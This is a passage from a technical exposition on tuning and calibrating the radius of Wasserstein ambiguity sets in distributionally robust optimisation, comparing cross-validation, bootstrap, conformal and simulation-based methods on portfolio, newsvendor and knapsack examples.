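Tuning the radius for performance still lowered reliability, even with the best possible radius, so better tuning would not solve the problem. Performance peaks at the critical radius described earlier, and reliability rises steeply near it. If tuning selects a radius slightly below the critical radius, the portfolio can be much less reliable while performing almost as well.

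All the tuned radii fell at a rate of about N^(−1/2), for reasons given in a later section. So a hundred times as much data shrinks the tuned radius to about a tenth of its original value. The coverage formula with m = 10 would shrink it only to 63%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the formula's rate is too pessimistic in practice.

### No coverage guarantee

A cross-validated radius has no coverage guarantee, and in high dimensions its coverage can be exactly zero. In the portfolio experiment, for example, a comparison of volumes shows that the empirical distribution of any 3,000 points is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.26 from the true distribution of returns, in the norm that the experiment used. The largest radius on the grid was 0.9. If the tuned radius was at most 0.9 with 30 samples and then fell as N^(−1/2), it was at most 0.09 with 3,000. A ball of that radius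 can't contain the true distribution, whichever samples the investor draws.

The certificate can still be valid for many datasets, but this can't be because the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. Cross-validation doesn't check whether the certificate is valid, since its score measures only the loss of the decisions on held-out data. Two radii that lead to the same decision get the same score, even if one of them gives a certificate that is far too low.

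The lowest score is not a safe substitute for the certificate. For a radius fixed in advance, the score is an unbiased estimate of the cost of the decision computed from the training part. But picking the radius with the lowest score brings back the optimiser's curse, though more mildly because the choice is among a few dozen candidates instead of all possible decisions.

With the holdout method, there is a simple correction for this. Suppose the cost always lies in an interval of length R, the grid has K radii and the validation part has V samples. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the K decisions with a failure probability of β/K, shows that with probability at least 1 − β every decision's true expected cost is at most its score plus

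R·√(ln(K/β)/(2V)).

For 28 radii, 200 validation samples and β = 5%, this margin is 0.126·R in any dimension. The bound applies to the decisions computed from the training part, so it does not cover a decision found by solving the problem again with all the data. The guarantee comes from the validation data alone, and the Wasserstein ball only helps to find a good decision.

### Do tuned radii shrink as fast as valid ones?

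Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, compared a radius that users can compute with two that they would like to know. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome, such as the level that demand exceeds 10% of the time, from a set of inputs. They simulated a linear model with 30 inputs and between 10 and 10,000 training samples, repeating each setting 100 times. They used the type-2 distance and recorded three radii:

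- the radius from 5-fold cross-validation
- the radius with the lowest cost on 10,000 test samples
- the smallest radius whose certificate was at least the decision's cost on the test samples in 95% of the trials.

All three fell at a rate of about N^(−1/2). *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) had reported the same result for a classification problem, using the same three ways of choosing the radius and 100,000 test samples.

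This is good evidence that cross-validation tracks the best radius as the dataset grows. But it doesn't show that a cross-validated radius gives a reliable certificate, because two radii can shrink at the same rate and still differ by a constant factor. If the cross-validated radius were always half the valid one, the certificate would fail too often no matter how much data the user collected.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, gives a reliable certificate for this problem. The constant in their theorem is too large for practical use. With 30 inputs, the theorem gives a radius of more than 20 even at 10,000 samples, while the largest radius on their search grid was 2. A user may therefore still need tuning to set the size of the radius, even when theory and tuning agree on how fast it should shrink as N grows.

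### Tuning for a constraint instead of a cost

Sometimes the user cares most about how often a decision violates a constraint. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2020) considers problems in which a set of constraints must hold together with at least a given probability under every distribution in the ball. In such problems, the user can choose the smallest radius that keeps the violation rate below the target, since a larger one would only make the decision more cautious.

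Xie's example is a knapsack problem. The user chooses fractions of 20 items to maximise their total value, subject to ten capacity limits that must all hold with probability at least 95%. The items' weights are random, and the user has 100 samples of them. Xie created 11 instances with different degrees of correlation between the weights in the ten constraints, and tried radii of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.1. The steps were:

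1. Solve the problem at each radius.
2. Estimate the probability that the solution breaks a limit, using 10,000 new samples.
3. Repeat this ten times and take the 90th percentile of the estimates.
4. Choose the smallest radius for which this percentile is at most 5%.

The chosen radii were between 0.01 and 0.03. The non-robust solutions broke a limit with probability 8% to 15%. With the chosen radii, the probability fell to between 2.8% and 4.7%, and the total value of the items fell by 2% to 7%. The correlation had no clear effect on the best radius, but the radius tended to be larger in instances where the non-robust solution broke the limits more often.

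Xie calls this cross-validation, but the 10,000 samples in step 2 were new draws from the true distribution, which a real user doesn't have. The experiment therefore shows that a small radius can fix the violations with little loss in objective value, but not whether a user could find that radius from the 100 samples alone.

Choosing the radius by holdout would be difficult with only 100 samples. If the user held out 20 of them, the estimated violation rate could only be a multiple of 5%. A solution that breaks a limit 10% of the time would have a 39% chance of showing at most one violation in those 20 samples, and so would appear to meet the target.

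Two of Xie's practical suggestions also apply with real validation data. One is to solve the problem without robustness first and use the solution's violation rate to decide which radii to try. The other is to work down from the largest radius, because a solution that is feasible at one radius is also feasible at any smaller one and so gives the solver a starting point for the next problem.

### How tuning goes wrong

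A holdout set can have too few samples to compare radii reliably. With 30 samples, an 80/20 split leaves six for validation, and in the portfolio problem the average of the worst 20% of six losses depends mostly on the largest one. To check for this, a user can repeat the tuning with several random splits. If the chosen radius varies widely between splits, the differences between the radii's validation scores are largely noise.

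When cross-validation is noisy, tuning can give worse decisions than not tuning. In *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) used cross-validation on only 15 samples to tune a penalty on the size of newsvendors' orders. The tuned decisions did worse than SAA, even though the grid included a penalty of zero, which is SAA. Meng et al. attribute this to cross-validation errors caused by the small sample. Another possible cause is that the test data came from a different distribution than the tuning samples, so a penalty that was right for one could have been wrong for the other.

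More samples in total don't always help if there are still few for each unknown quantity. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) describes a proof by Gupta and Rusmevichientong that holdout, 5-fold, 10-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can all perform poorly on problems with many uncertain parameters and little data on each, even very simple ones. When the estimates are already imprecise, leaving out even a little data makes the decision much worse, so the score describes a decision quite unlike the one the user would get from the full dataset.

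If the lowest score is at the largest or smallest radius in the grid, the best radius may lie outside it. In two of Xie's 11 instances, the chosen radius was 0.01, the smallest available, so a smaller one might have been enough. The grid also has to suit the units of the data. Radii from 0.001 to 0.9 make sense for yearly returns written as fractions, but if the same returns are in percent, the grid must run from 0.1 to 90.

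Extending the grid upwards doesn't help once the decision stops changing. With the norm used in the portfolio experiment, the optimal portfolio is exactly the equal split above some finite radius, so the score is constant there. A minimum in this region means that the equal split scored best on the validation data, but gives no reason to prefer one of these radii to another. The factory's decision likewise stops changing after it switches to the contract at ε = 1.

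For the newsvendor in an earlier section, who loses 3 per unit of unmet demand and 1 per unsold unit, every radius leads to the same order when demand is unrestricted. All the scores are therefore equal, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines the radius. The certificate still rises by 3 per unit of ε, so this rule also determines the reported bound. A user can detect the problem by printing the scores and decisions next to the radii.

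Zhang and colleagues point out the same problem in an earlier quantile regression method, where the radius has no effect on the predicted quantile. Switching to a type-2 ball removes the problem. Their formula implies that the newsvendor's order then rises by about 0.58 for each unit of ε, because running out costs more than having stock left over. Limits on demand can also make the order depend on the radius. If demand must lie between 0 and U, the order at very large radii is 0.75·U, whatever the data.

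In k-fold cross-validation, each radius is tuned on a fraction (k − 1)/k of the data. If the best radius falls as N^(−1/2), the chosen radius is too large for the full dataset by about 41% with two folds, 12% with five and 5% with ten. Multiplying it by √((k − 1)/k) corrects the excess.

This correction rarely matters much. On the grid in the portfolio experiment, the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is far larger than 12%. The uncorrected radius is also conservative for the certificate, so a user who cares about reliability may prefer to keep it. The holdout method without step 6 needs no correction, because the final decision uses the same training samples as the tuning.

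### Cheaper substitutes

Cross-validation is slow when each DRO problem is hard to solve. For linear regression with many inputs, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) derives a way to calculate the error at each radius without splitting the data. The model is y = θ₀·x + noise, and the adversary can perturb the inputs x but not the outcome y. The error is the squared error of the estimated coefficients, ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/d, where d is the number of inputs. In the analysis, d and N grow together at a fixed ratio, and the radius shrinks at the rate N^(−1/2).

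This error converges to a fixed number, even though the estimate and the data are random. The number comes from an optimisation problem with at most four scalar variables, however many inputs the regression has. The radius and the ratio d/N appear in that problem, so a user can solve it for a range of radii and pick the one with the smallest error. One version of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, which focuses on tuning, reports in its abstract that this radius matches the one from cross-validation in numerical experiments and takes a fraction of the computation to find.

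The calculation requires the noise distribution and the distribution of the true coefficients, which users often don't know. If a user estimates these from the data, the result is only as good as the estimates. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variances, although Aolaritei and colleagues find in simulations that the results hold more widely. For the type-2 distance, the exact result requires an upper limit on d/N. The formula gives the error in the coefficients, so it doesn't show whether a certificate is valid.

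Meng and colleagues propose a shortcut for a wider range of problems, which doesn't involve tuning a radius at all. They start from two decisions. One is the SAA decision, x_SAA. The other is the robust decision, x_RO, which has the lowest cost under the single worst outcome and is what DRO gives at a very large radius. They then consider only the decisions on the line between the two,

x(λ) = (1 − λ)·x_SAA + λ·x_RO, with λ between 0 and 1,

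and choose λ by cross-validation. The robust decision doesn't depend on the samples, so the user computes it once. Each fold then requires only an SAA problem and some averages over the validation samples. With five folds and 31 radii, ordinary cross-validation would mean solving 155 DRO problems.

The table compares the shortcut with cross-validated Wasserstein DRO on two problems, each with 8 to 20 uncertain quantities and 100 simulated datasets.

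| Problem | Samples | Share of DRO's median improvement over SAA | Speed compared with DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor with several items | 15 | 85–110% | about 1,000 times faster |
| Appointment scheduling | 10 | 45–70% | 1,000 to 10,000 times faster |

The newsvendor result is less general than it looks because Meng and colleagues tested on a shifted distribution, in which 20% of each item's demand distribution was uniform over its whole range. They added the shift because SAA is already hard to beat without one. The appointment problem used the same distribution for training and testing, and there the shortcut lost 30% to 55% of the benefit. The shortcut may still be the only practical choice for large problems, since the exact DRO formulation of the newsvendor problem with 20 items ran out of memory at 64 GB.

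For costs that depend on ξ only through a weighted sum with weights x, they also prove a limit on what the shortcut loses. If the data lie in a set of diameter D and the cost of the SAA decision has slope at most κ, the best decision on the line has a worst-case cost at most

ε·(1 − ε/D)·κ

above the optimum, for any ε up to D. The loss is zero at both ends and can be largest at ε = D/2. This bound concerns the worst-case cost over the ball, not the true expected cost. The shortcut itself yields a decision without a radius, so a user who also wants a certificate still has to choose a radius at which to compute it.

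## Choosing the radius to meet a reliability target

Tuning the radius for low cost does not control how reliable the certificate is. A user who must report a bound that holds with, say, 90% probability can instead choose the radius to target that probability. Some methods aim for the ambiguity set to contain P, while others aim only for the certificate to hold. The latter usually give a smaller radius, but it is valid only for one cost function and one set of allowed decisions.

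### Bootstrapping the certificate

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn aim at reliability. They want the smallest radius with a reliability of 1 − β. Finding it exactly would require many datasets from P, and the user has only one. The bootstrap imitates the missing datasets by resampling:

1. Draw k resamples of N points each from the data, with replacement. Each resample misses about 37% of the original samples, which become its validation set.
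2. For each resample and each candidate radius, solve the DRO problem with the ball centred on the resample. Record the certificate, and estimate the decision's cost from the validation set.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least the estimated cost in at least (1 − β)k resamples.
4. Solve the problem again at this radius with all N original samples, and report the new decision and its certificate.

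They tested this on the ten-asset market from the previous section, with 50 resamples and reliability targets of 90% and 75%. A target of 90% means the certificate must hold in at least 45 of the 50 resamples. With 28 candidate radii, the investor solves 1,400 DRO problems before the final one, ten times as many as for 5-fold cross-validation.

In both cases, the reliability over 200 simulated datasets was noticeably higher than the target. This is safe, but it means the radius was larger than it had to be. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that the resamples may bias the radius because they all come from the same data and so are not independent.

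Another possible cause is that the bootstrap makes ε cover a larger error than the certificate requires. Suppose the factory must buy on the spot market, so that its certificate is the average observed price plus ε. The certificate holds if ε covers the error in that average, but in the bootstrap ε has to cover the gap between the resample's average and the validation set's average. This gap tends to be larger because the validation set is small, so its average is noisy, and because high prices that land in the validation set are missing from the resample, so the two averages err in opposite directions. For large N, the standard deviation of the gap is √(e + 2) ≈ 2.17 times the standard error of the average price. With many resamples, a 90% target then gives a reliability of about 99.7%, and a 75% target gives about 93%.

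Neither explanation fits all the results. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also built a certificate for SAA by adding a constant to its reported cost, and chose the constant with a variant of the same bootstrap. The reliability of this certificate closely matched the target, even though dependent resamples and noisy validation sets should affect the constant too.

The procedure has no finite-sample guarantee. If the data are 100 zeros, as in an earlier section, every resample is also all zeros, and the bootstrap gives a radius of 0 however distant the unseen outcome is. Using few resamples also makes the estimated reliability imprecise. With 50 resamples, an estimate of 90% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points even if the resamples were independent.

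### Bootstrapping the distance

*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) uses a bootstrap to aim for coverage. It draws resamples from the distribution at the centre of the ball, computes the Wasserstein distance from each resample to the centre, and takes the 1 − β quantile of these distances as the radius. This doesn't require solving any DRO problems, so it often takes much less computation. The method assumes that the resamples differ from the data about as much as the data differ from P.

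The analogy between resampling the data and sampling from P works well when the data take only a few values. Suppose the spot price is 4 or 14 euros with equal probability, and a sample of 100 prices splits evenly. The distance from a resample to the sample has the same distribution as the distance from a sample to P. Resampling gives a 95% radius of 1 euro, which is also the smallest radius with at least 95% coverage.

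With continuous data in many dimensions, the bootstrap gives a radius that is too small. A resample contains only observed points, so turning it into the empirical distribution requires moving only about 37% of its mass. Turning the empirical distribution into P requires moving all of the mass, because P puts none on the observed points. In very high dimensions, independent points are nearly all the same distance apart, so the bootstrap distances are only about 37% of the true distance. They also vary little between resamples, so a higher confidence level barely helps and coverage is close to zero.

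A bootstrap around a fitted model can similarly miss errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) fits a smooth curve that measures how well a predictive model is calibrated, then refits the curve on resampled data to set a radius. The paper warns that the spread of the refitted curves does not account for the bias that smoothing introduces. Every refit can have the same bias, so a narrow spread doesn't mean the curve is accurate.

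### Learning the radius from other datasets

Guo's *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* uses other datasets to achieve coverage. Suppose a company runs factories in many regional electricity markets, each with its own price distribution and data. Guo calls the problem in each market a task. If the company knows how far the centre of the ball was from the true distribution in past tasks, it can use those distances to choose a radius for a new task.

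The method has two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the distance from features of a dataset, such as its size, dimension and volatility. This prediction has no guarantee, so the second stage corrects it by split-conformal calibration, a technique that uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin:

1. Set aside T tasks that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each one, subtract the predicted distance from the true distance. Call the result the residual.
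3. Let k be (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, and find the k-th smallest residual. If k is T + 1, the margin is infinite.
4. For the new task, add this residual to the predicted distance. If the sum is negative, use a radius of zero.

The table shows a made-up calibration with nine markets, in euros.

| Market | Predicted distance | True distance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.02 | −0.08 |
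| B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| I | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest residual is 0.11. If the model predicts a distance of 0.65 in a tenth market, the radius is 0.65 + 0.11 = 0.76. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the radius is 0.90. For 95% coverage, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine residuals, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius requires at least 19 calibration tasks at 95% coverage and 99 at 99%.

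The proof assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The new market's residual is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it is one of the eight smallest with probability at least 80%. When it is, the true distance is at most the radius. A poor predictive model makes the radius larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

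This is consistent with the earlier result that no rule that gives a finite radius can guarantee coverage for every distribution, because exchangeability is an assumption about P. It means a market with rare, enormous price spikes is as likely to appear among the calibration tasks as to be the new one.

The guarantee is an average over tasks, so coverage that is higher than necessary in calm markets can offset coverage that is too low in volatile ones. Guo shows that the smallest radius with the required coverage for every value of the features is the 1 − β quantile of the distance given those features. A user would have to estimate this quantile, and the conformal correction ensures the required coverage only on average.

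### Where the true distances come from

To compute a residual, the user must know the distance to the true distribution in each calibration task. Guo acknowledges that this distance is unavailable in an ordinary application with a single source of data. The user could simulate tasks from known distributions, but real tasks then have to resemble the simulated ones. The user could instead replace each true distance with an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. If the estimate for the new task would be too low with probability at most γ, coverage is at least 1 − β − γ.

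For example, suppose each calibration market has 10,000 independent prices between 0 and 20 euros. The company can take 100 of them as the small dataset and measure the distance from the centre of its ball to the empirical distribution of all 10,000. By the one-dimensional formula from an earlier section, that empirical distribution is within 0.33 euros of the true one with probability 99%. Adding 0.33 to the measured distance gives an estimate with γ = 1%, so a radius calibrated for 95% coverage has at least 94%.

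This approach quickly becomes impractical as the dimension grows. With nine uncertain quantities, the 95% margin for 10,000 samples is 67% of the diameter of the set containing the data.

### Experiments with learned radii

Guo tested the method on simulated newsvendor and portfolio problems with a coverage target of 95%. The newsvendor lost 4 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold unit. The demand distributions came from five families, and the datasets had 20 to 500 samples. The investor chose among five assets using 25 samples. The table compares a bootstrapped radius around the empirical distribution with three radii around a distribution fitted by a predictive model.

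| Centre and radius | Newsvendor coverage | Newsvendor mean radius | Newsvendor mean regret | Portfolio coverage | Portfolio mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, bootstrapped | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Predictive, learned | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Predictive, learned and calibrated | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Predictive, fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 | 100% | 1.12 |

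Regret is the decision's true expected cost minus the lowest achievable cost. For the newsvendor, it is the same for all three predictive radii because the radius doesn't affect the order, as explained earlier. The lower regret in the first row therefore comes from centring the ball on the empirical distribution, and is not evidence for or against the bootstrap. Calibration made almost no difference here because the learned radius already had enough coverage.

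The coverage of the calibrated radius also varied widely around the average, from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand family and sample size. It fell clearly short of the target for several small datasets with contaminated demand.

In the portfolio problem, calibration raised coverage from 81% to 95% with only a slightly larger radius. But the certificate held in every test for all four methods, including bootstrapping, whose radius had 0% coverage. Regret was about 0.0033 for all four. An investor who needed only a reliable certificate would have gained nothing from the calibrated radius, which was almost five times as large as the bootstrapped one.

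The portfolio coverage figures are approximate because Guo estimated each distance with a faster method that compares 64 points and smooths the transport plan. The calculations for both centres met the convergence criterion for only 52% of the tasks. In a separate check against exact distances, the estimates had an average error of 25% in the ten cases that converged.

A predictive centre introduces another error because, to solve the DRO problem, the user usually replaces the fitted distribution with a finite number of scenarios drawn from it. In the newsvendor problem, a radius meant to give 95% coverage gave 87.5% with as many scenarios as samples, and 94.2% with ten times as many scenarios. The radius therefore has to cover both the error from using scenarios and the error in the model.

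Guo also tried predicting the return distribution from current market conditions with a neural network. The calibrated ball around the predicted distribution covered 94.7% of tasks under conditions like those in training, but only 19.4% when the model was deliberately misspecified. Across all conditions tested, it covered 70% and had higher regret than a calibrated ball around the empirical distribution, which covered 89%. In a separate simulation where the distribution changed over time, a fixed calibration covered 59% of time points and a continually adjusted one covered 95%. A later section discusses changing distributions.

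The last experiment used real returns from December 2007 to December 2025, for 49 US industries and for ten exchange-traded funds. The portfolio changed once a month, and each time only 12 past periods were available for calibration. This made k equal to 13 (13 × 0.95, rounded up), so the conformal radius was infinite. None of the five conformal variants produced a usable radius in the main tests.

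Guo therefore also tested a learned radius with an added safety margin, which has no conformal guarantee. The true distribution of returns is unknown, so the tests used later returns as a noisy substitute.

| Portfolio | Approximate coverage | Approximate reliability | Yearly return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries, bootstrapped radius | 0% | 80.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Industries, learned radius with margin | 94.0% | 91.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
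| Industries, equal split | – | – | 10.3% | 21.0% |
| Funds, bootstrapped radius | 0% | 91.7% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Funds, learned radius with margin | 95.4% | 98.6% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Funds, equal split | – | – | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The margin made the certificates more reliable than the bootstrap did, but the resulting portfolios were nearly identical to an equal split. The confidence intervals for the returns overlapped, so the data do not show that any method earned more. Guo concludes that calibration can improve reliability but does not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

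### Conformal thresholds for a single score

Conformal prediction more often works with individual observations than with whole datasets, and then it doesn't require true distances. Each observation gets a score, such as a forecast error, and the user wants a threshold that a new score will stay below with probability 1 − δ. Long, Zhao and colleagues compare conformal and DRO methods for this problem in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

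Both methods start from the empirical 1 − δ quantile of K observed scores and raise it. The conformal method moves to a higher quantile, at level

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

The DRO method adds a radius ε to the 1 − δ quantile. With K = 1,000, δ = 10% and β = 5%, its threshold is the 900th smallest score plus ε, while the conformal threshold is the 940th smallest score. For any distribution of independent scores, the conformal threshold is high enough with probability at least 95% over the observed data. The DRO threshold has the same guarantee if the ball contains P, but the radius then depends on the unknown density of P, as an earlier section showed.

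A user might therefore take the difference between the 940th and the 900th score as the radius. Long and colleagues suggest this as a starting point for tuning, but point out that it is not generally a valid Wasserstein radius. Coverage concerns the whole distribution, so a conformal guarantee for one quantile does not establish it.

Suppose half of the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the other half between 10 and 11. The 90% quantile is 10.8, and the two scores are about 0.08 apart. The paper measures distance by the farthest that any mass has to move. Unless exactly 500 of the 1,000 scores fall in each group, some mass has to cross the gap of 9 between them, so a ball of radius 0.08 contains P at most 2.5% of the time. Even with the type-1 distance, coverage is at most about 41%. The conformal threshold is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the lower scores are distributed.

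The threshold and the certificate also bound different quantities. If the score is the cost of a decision fixed in advance, the threshold bounds that cost in 90% of future cases, whereas the certificate bounds the expected cost. If the user chooses the decision with the same data, the observed costs are not comparable with future ones, so the conformal guarantee does not apply.

Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default for independent data. DRO can give a tighter threshold when high scores are sparse. With 1,000 exponentially distributed scores, the conformal threshold averaged 2.80 and a DRO threshold averaged 2.48, compared with a true 90% quantile of 2.30. But that DRO radius had already met the target in simulations from the same distribution, and a user can't run those simulations without knowing the distribution.

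Their image-classification experiment shows why the guarantee needs a separate confidence level β for the observed data. Standard split-conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets. It achieved this average, but only 55% of the 1,000 calibration sets gave a threshold with at least 90% coverage. A version with the additional confidence requirement reached at least 90% coverage for 90% of the sets.

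The same applies to Guo's calibrated radius, whose guarantee is also an average. With 19 independent calibration tasks and a 95% target, the margin is the largest residual. The radius then has a 14% chance (0.9^19) of covering less than 90% of new tasks. A user who sets the margin to the largest residual needs 59 calibration tasks to be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of new tasks, because 0.95^59 is just below 5%.

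### Simulating from a family of distributions

A user who knows the general form of P can find a radius by simulation. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that P belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. Their procedure aims at coverage:

1. Choose many values of the parameters, at random or on a grid.
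2. For each value, simulate many datasets of N samples.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between each simulated dataset and the distribution that generated it.
4. For each parameter value, find the smallest radius that is at least as large as a share 1 − β of these distances.
5. Use the largest of these radii.

Step 5 is necessary because the user doesn't know the true parameters. The observed data determine only N, unless the user also uses them to narrow down the parameters.

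In their example, incidents occur in a city that is 10 units long and 1 unit wide. The incidents follow a mixture of three uniform distributions, each with a weight within 0.1 of 1/3. For 100 samples and 70% confidence, the simulated radius is 0.319. The earlier section's formula for bounded two-dimensional data gives 5.1 for the same sample size and confidence. The simulated radius is much smaller because the simulation covers only this narrow family of distributions and avoids the slack in a general proof.

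The guarantee depends on the family containing the true distribution. A family of normal distributions, for instance, does not model rare price spikes, so a radius simulated from it does not account for them. The simulated radius is also approximate, because the worst parameter value may lie between those tested and each quantile is estimated from a finite number of datasets. Papagoudis and Boskos recommend the procedure for families with few parameters in a bounded range, and leave finite-sample guarantees for their new ambiguity sets to future work.

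They used the procedure to compare the ball with their own set, which divides the city into three regions and gives each its own transport budget, here 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. A single ball allows the adversary to use its whole budget in the region that matters most for the decision. They calibrated both sets to 70% coverage and used them to place two fire stations. Across 100 simulated datasets, their set gave a lower true expected cost than the ball in 93% of cases for one station and 68% for the other.

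The user could also use the same simulation to target reliability. In step 3, the user would solve the DRO problem for each simulated dataset and record the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least the decision's true expected cost. The user can compute that expected cost because the simulated distribution is known. This would take far more computation, and the user would have to repeat it for every new cost function.

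## Smaller radii that protect the decision, not the whole distribution

As the first section showed, a certificate can be valid even when the ball does not contain P, because it only has to bound one expected cost. For some costs, we can calculate exactly how large ε must be for the certificate to be valid.

### A linear cost

Suppose the cost is linear, x·ξ = x₁ξ₁ + … + x_mξ_m, like the loss on a portfolio with weights x. Let μ be the true mean of ξ and μ̂ the sample mean. By the slope formula in the first section, the worst-case cost of x is x·μ̂ + ε‖x‖*, where the dual norm ‖x‖* is the most that the cost can change when ξ moves by one unit. The certificate is valid for every x under a simple condition:

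1. The worst-case cost of x is at least its true expected cost if x·μ̂ + ε‖x‖* ≥ x·μ.
2. Rearranging gives ε‖x‖* ≥ x·(μ − μ̂).
3. By the definition of the dual norm, x·(μ − μ̂) is at most ‖x‖*·‖μ − μ̂‖. The inequality therefore holds for every x as soon as ε ≥ ‖μ − μ̂‖.

So ε only has to cover the error in the sample mean, measured in the norm that defines the Wasserstein distance. No smaller radius works for every x, because some x makes step 3 an equality. The factory in the first section had a sample mean of 9. When the true mean was 9.6, it needed a radius of at least 0.6, so its certificate failed at 0.3 and held at 0.8. Blanchet and colleagues derive the same worst-case cost for a type-2 ball in their 2021 tutorial, so the same condition applies to that ball.

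For ten independent quantities with variance 1 and N = 1,000, the error in each coordinate of the mean has variance 1/1,000. The squared Euclidean norm of the whole error therefore averages 10/1,000 = 0.01. The norm itself is typically about 0.1, and its 95% quantile is about 0.135.

This radius is far too small for coverage. If the ten quantities are uniform, they fill a cube with sides of about 3.5. The comparison of volumes in an earlier section then shows that any 1,000 points are at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.4 from P. A ball of radius 0.135 therefore never contains P, yet with 95% probability its certificate is valid for every linear cost at once.

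### Why the radius shrinks as N^(−1/2)

With m independent quantities of variance 1, the typical error in the mean is √(m/N), so the dimension m changes the constant but not the exponent of N. Halving the radius takes four times as much data whether m is 1 or 10, whereas halving a coverage radius at m = 10 takes 1,024 times as much.

The dual form of the Wasserstein distance, a maximum over functions with slope at most 1, explains the difference. One of these functions is the distance from ξ to the nearest sample, which is zero at every sample but has an expected value under P of at least 1.4 in the cube example. A coverage radius has to allow for functions like this, which vary on the scale of the gaps between samples.

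The certificate involves only the costs of the allowed decisions. When the slope formula applies, it holds for all of them as soon as

ε ≥ max over x of (E_P[h(x, ξ)] − sample average of h(x, ξ)) / κ(x).

For one decision fixed in advance, the numerator is the error in an average of N independent numbers. If their variance is finite, this error is of order N^(−1/2), whatever the dimension of ξ. But the user chooses the decision x after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all decisions simultaneously. This requirement raises the constant but doesn't change the rate, provided the family of cost functions isn't too rich.

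The tutorial also explains why radii tuned for out-of-sample performance shrank at the rate N^(−1/2) in the experiments described earlier. For smooth convex costs and a type-2 ball, robustness shifts the decision in proportion to ε, while the sampling error in the SAA decision is of order N^(−1/2). If ε shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/2), the shift eventually outweighs the sampling error and DRO converges more slowly than SAA. With a coverage radius, halving the error in the decision takes 2^m times as much data. If ε shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the DRO decision soon becomes indistinguishable from the SAA decision.

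### Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference

For nonlinear costs, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, choose the radius based on the best decision instead of the whole distribution. Let x\* be the decision with the lowest expected cost under P, and let g(ξ) be the derivative of the cost with respect to x at x\*. If the cost is smooth and convex in x, x\* satisfies the optimality condition E_P[g(ξ)] = 0. The sample average of g is usually slightly different from zero, so the SAA decision usually differs slightly from x\*.

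The method has four steps:

1. Consider all distributions Q with E_Q[g(ξ)] = 0. These are the distributions under which x\* is optimal, and P is one of them.
2. Find the one nearest to the empirical distribution, and call its distance R. This is the smallest radius at which the ball contains a distribution that makes x\* optimal.
3. Derive the limiting distribution of √N·R as N grows.
4. Take the 1 − β quantile of that limit and divide it by √N. The result is ε.

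R cannot exceed the distance to P, since P is one of the candidates in step 2. It is usually much smaller because the nearest candidate only has to bring the average of g to zero. That average is off by an amount of order N^(−1/2), so moving each sample by a distance of the same order is enough.

For the type-2 distance, the limit in step 3 is

N·R² → max over ζ of (2ζ·H − E_P[‖ζ·Dg(ξ)‖*²]).

H is a normal random vector with mean zero and the same covariance as g, and it represents the sampling error that the ball has to correct. Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to ξ, which determines how much a given movement of the data corrects. With a single decision variable and a single uncertain quantity, the 95% radius reduces to

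ε = 1.96 · (standard deviation of g) / (√N · root mean square of g′).

Suppose a user predicts a spot price, with the squared error (ξ − x)² as the loss. The best prediction x\* is the true mean, and R is exactly the size of the error in the sample mean, because shifting every sample by that error corrects the mean with the least transport. With 1,000 prices and a standard deviation of 3 euros, the 95% radius is 0.19 euros. The coverage radius for prices between 0 and 20 euros was 0.86.

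The limit depends on P and x\*, but the user can estimate what is needed. The tutorial gives a recipe:

1. Solve the SAA problem, and compute the derivative g at each sample with the SAA decision in place of x\*.
2. Draw normal vectors with the sample covariance of these derivatives.
3. Evaluate the maximum in the limit law for each vector, using sample averages for the expectations, and take the 1 − β quantile.
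4. Divide the quantile by N, take the square root, and solve the DRO problem once at this radius.

### A plausible decision is not a valid certificate

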